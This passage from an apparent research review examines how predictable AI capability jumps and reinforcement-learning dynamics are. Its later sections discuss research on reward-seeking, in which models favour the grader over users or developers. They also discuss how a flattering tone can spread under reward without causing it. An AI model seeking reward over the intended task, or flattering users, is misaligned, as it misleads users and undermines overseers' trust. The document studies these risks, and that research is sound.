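At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As the models grew, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A developer who trains one model at each size will therefore see a jump whenever one model falls in the failing group and the next in the successful one. The successful group first appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded.

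Small pilot runs can therefore miss an ability that models of their size can learn. If 10% of runs at a given size succeed, three pilot runs at that size will all fail 73% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the half-billion-parameter model with 80 different seeds, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 5% of the data were MMLU questions, most models couldn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. The split also appeared in the loss on the questions, so it wasn't an artifact of measuring accuracy.

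This experiment mostly measures whether a model relearns the answer format, and resetting two parts of a trained model is a weak substitute for pretraining it again. The fifty Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, which did start from scratch, mostly behaved alike, so not everything a language model learns shows a two-way split. Where a split does exist, a forecast should give the probability of success at each scale, which a laboratory that can afford only one frontier run cannot measure directly.

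### Benchmark trends and the record of 2026

Extrapolation is much easier once models beat chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* predicts emergence across a fourfold increase in compute. It contrasts this with OpenAI's forecasts, which covered a 1,000-fold increase for abilities on which models already beat chance.

Even so, a capability can arrive earlier than trends predict. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Epoch found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Comparing finished models can't show whether the ability to exploit flaws arrived suddenly during training or built up steadily and became visible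 only at release.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology, but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a step change in advance. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) goes further and says that evaluations can't predict what the next generation of models will do. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has therefore made evaluations its second priority, behind research on how training shapes behaviour.

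Forecasts about a fixed model are better supported. Barez and colleagues describe work that estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each query in a small sample. The highest probabilities in the sample grow predictably with the number of queries, which allows extrapolation to about 1,000 times as many. Developers can use this to anticipate rare failures in wide use, but it doesn't predict what a larger or longer-trained model will be able to do.

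### Predicting what reinforcement learning strengthens

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's highly rewarded answers more likely. The solvable attention models don't cover this stage. In 2026, several groups began to describe RL with ideas from population genetics, treating a behaviour as a trait that spreads or dies out among the model's answers.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) starts from the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and before RL. Its training method, GRPO, compares the reward for each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The difference from the group's average, in standard deviations, is the answer's advantage. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $\pi$ of answers and has mean advantage $\bar A$, each batch adds

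$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar A$$

to its log-weight, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe.

This rule implies a plateau of its own. Suppose there is only one alternative behaviour, whose reward is lower by $g$ standard deviations. Then $\bar A = g(1-\pi)$, and the alternative loses as much log-weight as the behaviour gains. For small steps, with $c = 2\kappa\eta g$ and $t$ counting batches,

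$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} = c\,\pi^2(1-\pi)^2$$

While $\pi$ is small, its growth rate is proportional to $\pi^2$. In linear attention with separate keys and queries, the value weight's growth rate is also proportional to its own square. In both cases, the time before rapid growth is inversely proportional to the starting value.

| Share of answers at the start | Batches until the share is one half, times $c$ | Part of the wait spent below 10% |
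|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | none |
| 1% | 108 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 99% |

A behaviour could therefore seem absent for most of a run and then become dominant, even though it followed a simple rule throughout. Unlike the solvable attention models, this rule uses quantities that a developer can measure before RL begins.

The calculation treats $g$ as constant, although the advantage can change as other behaviours spread. It also requires the developer to see the behaviour at least once, and a behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 answers will be missing from a sample of 1,000 about 90% of the time.

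The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares predicted and actual reward gains across 318 post-training runs. A behaviour's prevalence before RL was informative by itself, but some behaviours became much more or less common during RL. Adding the reward advantage made the predictions more accurate.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a more general rule, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. It relates the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with fitness. In RL, reward plays the role of fitness, so a trait that tends to accompany rewarded answers can spread even if it doesn't cause the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a flattering tone appears in 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If RL removed the wrong answers and changed nothing else, flattery would rise from 20% to 30%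 of answers, although the reward never depended on it. In the paper's experiments, the equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes in traits.

Weight updates also show regularity. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a single dominant direction in the updates accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning and changes linearly during training. Extrapolating from a short early window made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. That is impressive for average scores, but a rare behaviour could still depend on the missing few percent, and a linear path in the weights doesn't guarantee a gradual change in what the model does.

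### Will more varied training produce reward-seeking?

The most ambitious of these theories concern reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever its grader rewards instead of the intended task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. The framework has passed tests on several RL pipelines and models. Using it to forecast a whole run also requires assuming that the pressures measured now will persist or change in a known way.

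*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. If reward-seeking starts out less likely, enough extra variety in training can still make it dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The growth rule above suggests why. Suppose RL divides a fixed number of batches among $n$ environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets $1/n$ of the batches, so it takes $n$ times as long to spread, while a strategy that works everywhere benefits from every batch. If the general strategy starts at prevalence $p$ and each trick at $q$, and both earn the same advantage, the general strategy spreads first when $n > q/p$. If it starts ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many environments. This argument leaves out much of real training, including the possibility that a trick learned in one environment transfers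 to another.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compares versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The researchers measured this only in coding environments, where they expected the effect to be strongest.

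In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. The two runs may differ in the amount of RL, its variety or the model's starting behaviour. A successful theory should let us identify which of these matters, and so predict the result for a third model.

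### The cases for optimism and for scepticism

Optimists can point out that the phase change once looked like an unpredictable jump. Four years after its discovery, a formula with three constants predicts the onset to within a factor of about 1.6 in small models, and a warning signal inside the model can narrow the estimate during the run. Neither result required a complete theory of transformers. A rough estimate is also enough for developers to decide when to save more checkpoints and test more often. Frontier abilities may be easier to anticipate than induction heads in one respect, because they probably build on skills that earlier models already have in part. Fine-tuning and the new theories of RL both use such partial skills.

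Sceptics can reply that induction heads became the standard example because they are simple, occur in nearly every transformer and are easy to test for. Success with them is therefore weak evidence about abilities chosen because they are dangerous. Even for induction heads, the theory mostly came after the observations, and it got the effect of context length wrong at the batch sizes where the data are good. The formula that does work was fitted to many past runs of the same event, which can't be done for an ability that has never appeared.

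A skeptic could argue that safety requires a low rate of missed warnings, which none of these methods has demonstrated for a new ability. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about forecasting which training sequences a model will memorise. A false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, but a missed warning means training a full model that leaks the sequence.

The sceptics have the better case about new abilities, because every successful forecast has relied on a known mechanism, a fine-tuned version of the task or a behaviour that was already measurable. But developers can already use these methods for abilities they can name in advance, as the optimists argue. A laboratory could choose such an ability, record a forecast and an alarm threshold before its next run, test checkpoints frequently, and publish the misses and false alarms along with the successes. Barez and colleagues describe this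 kind of forecasting as underdeveloped for the capability changes that matter to safety.
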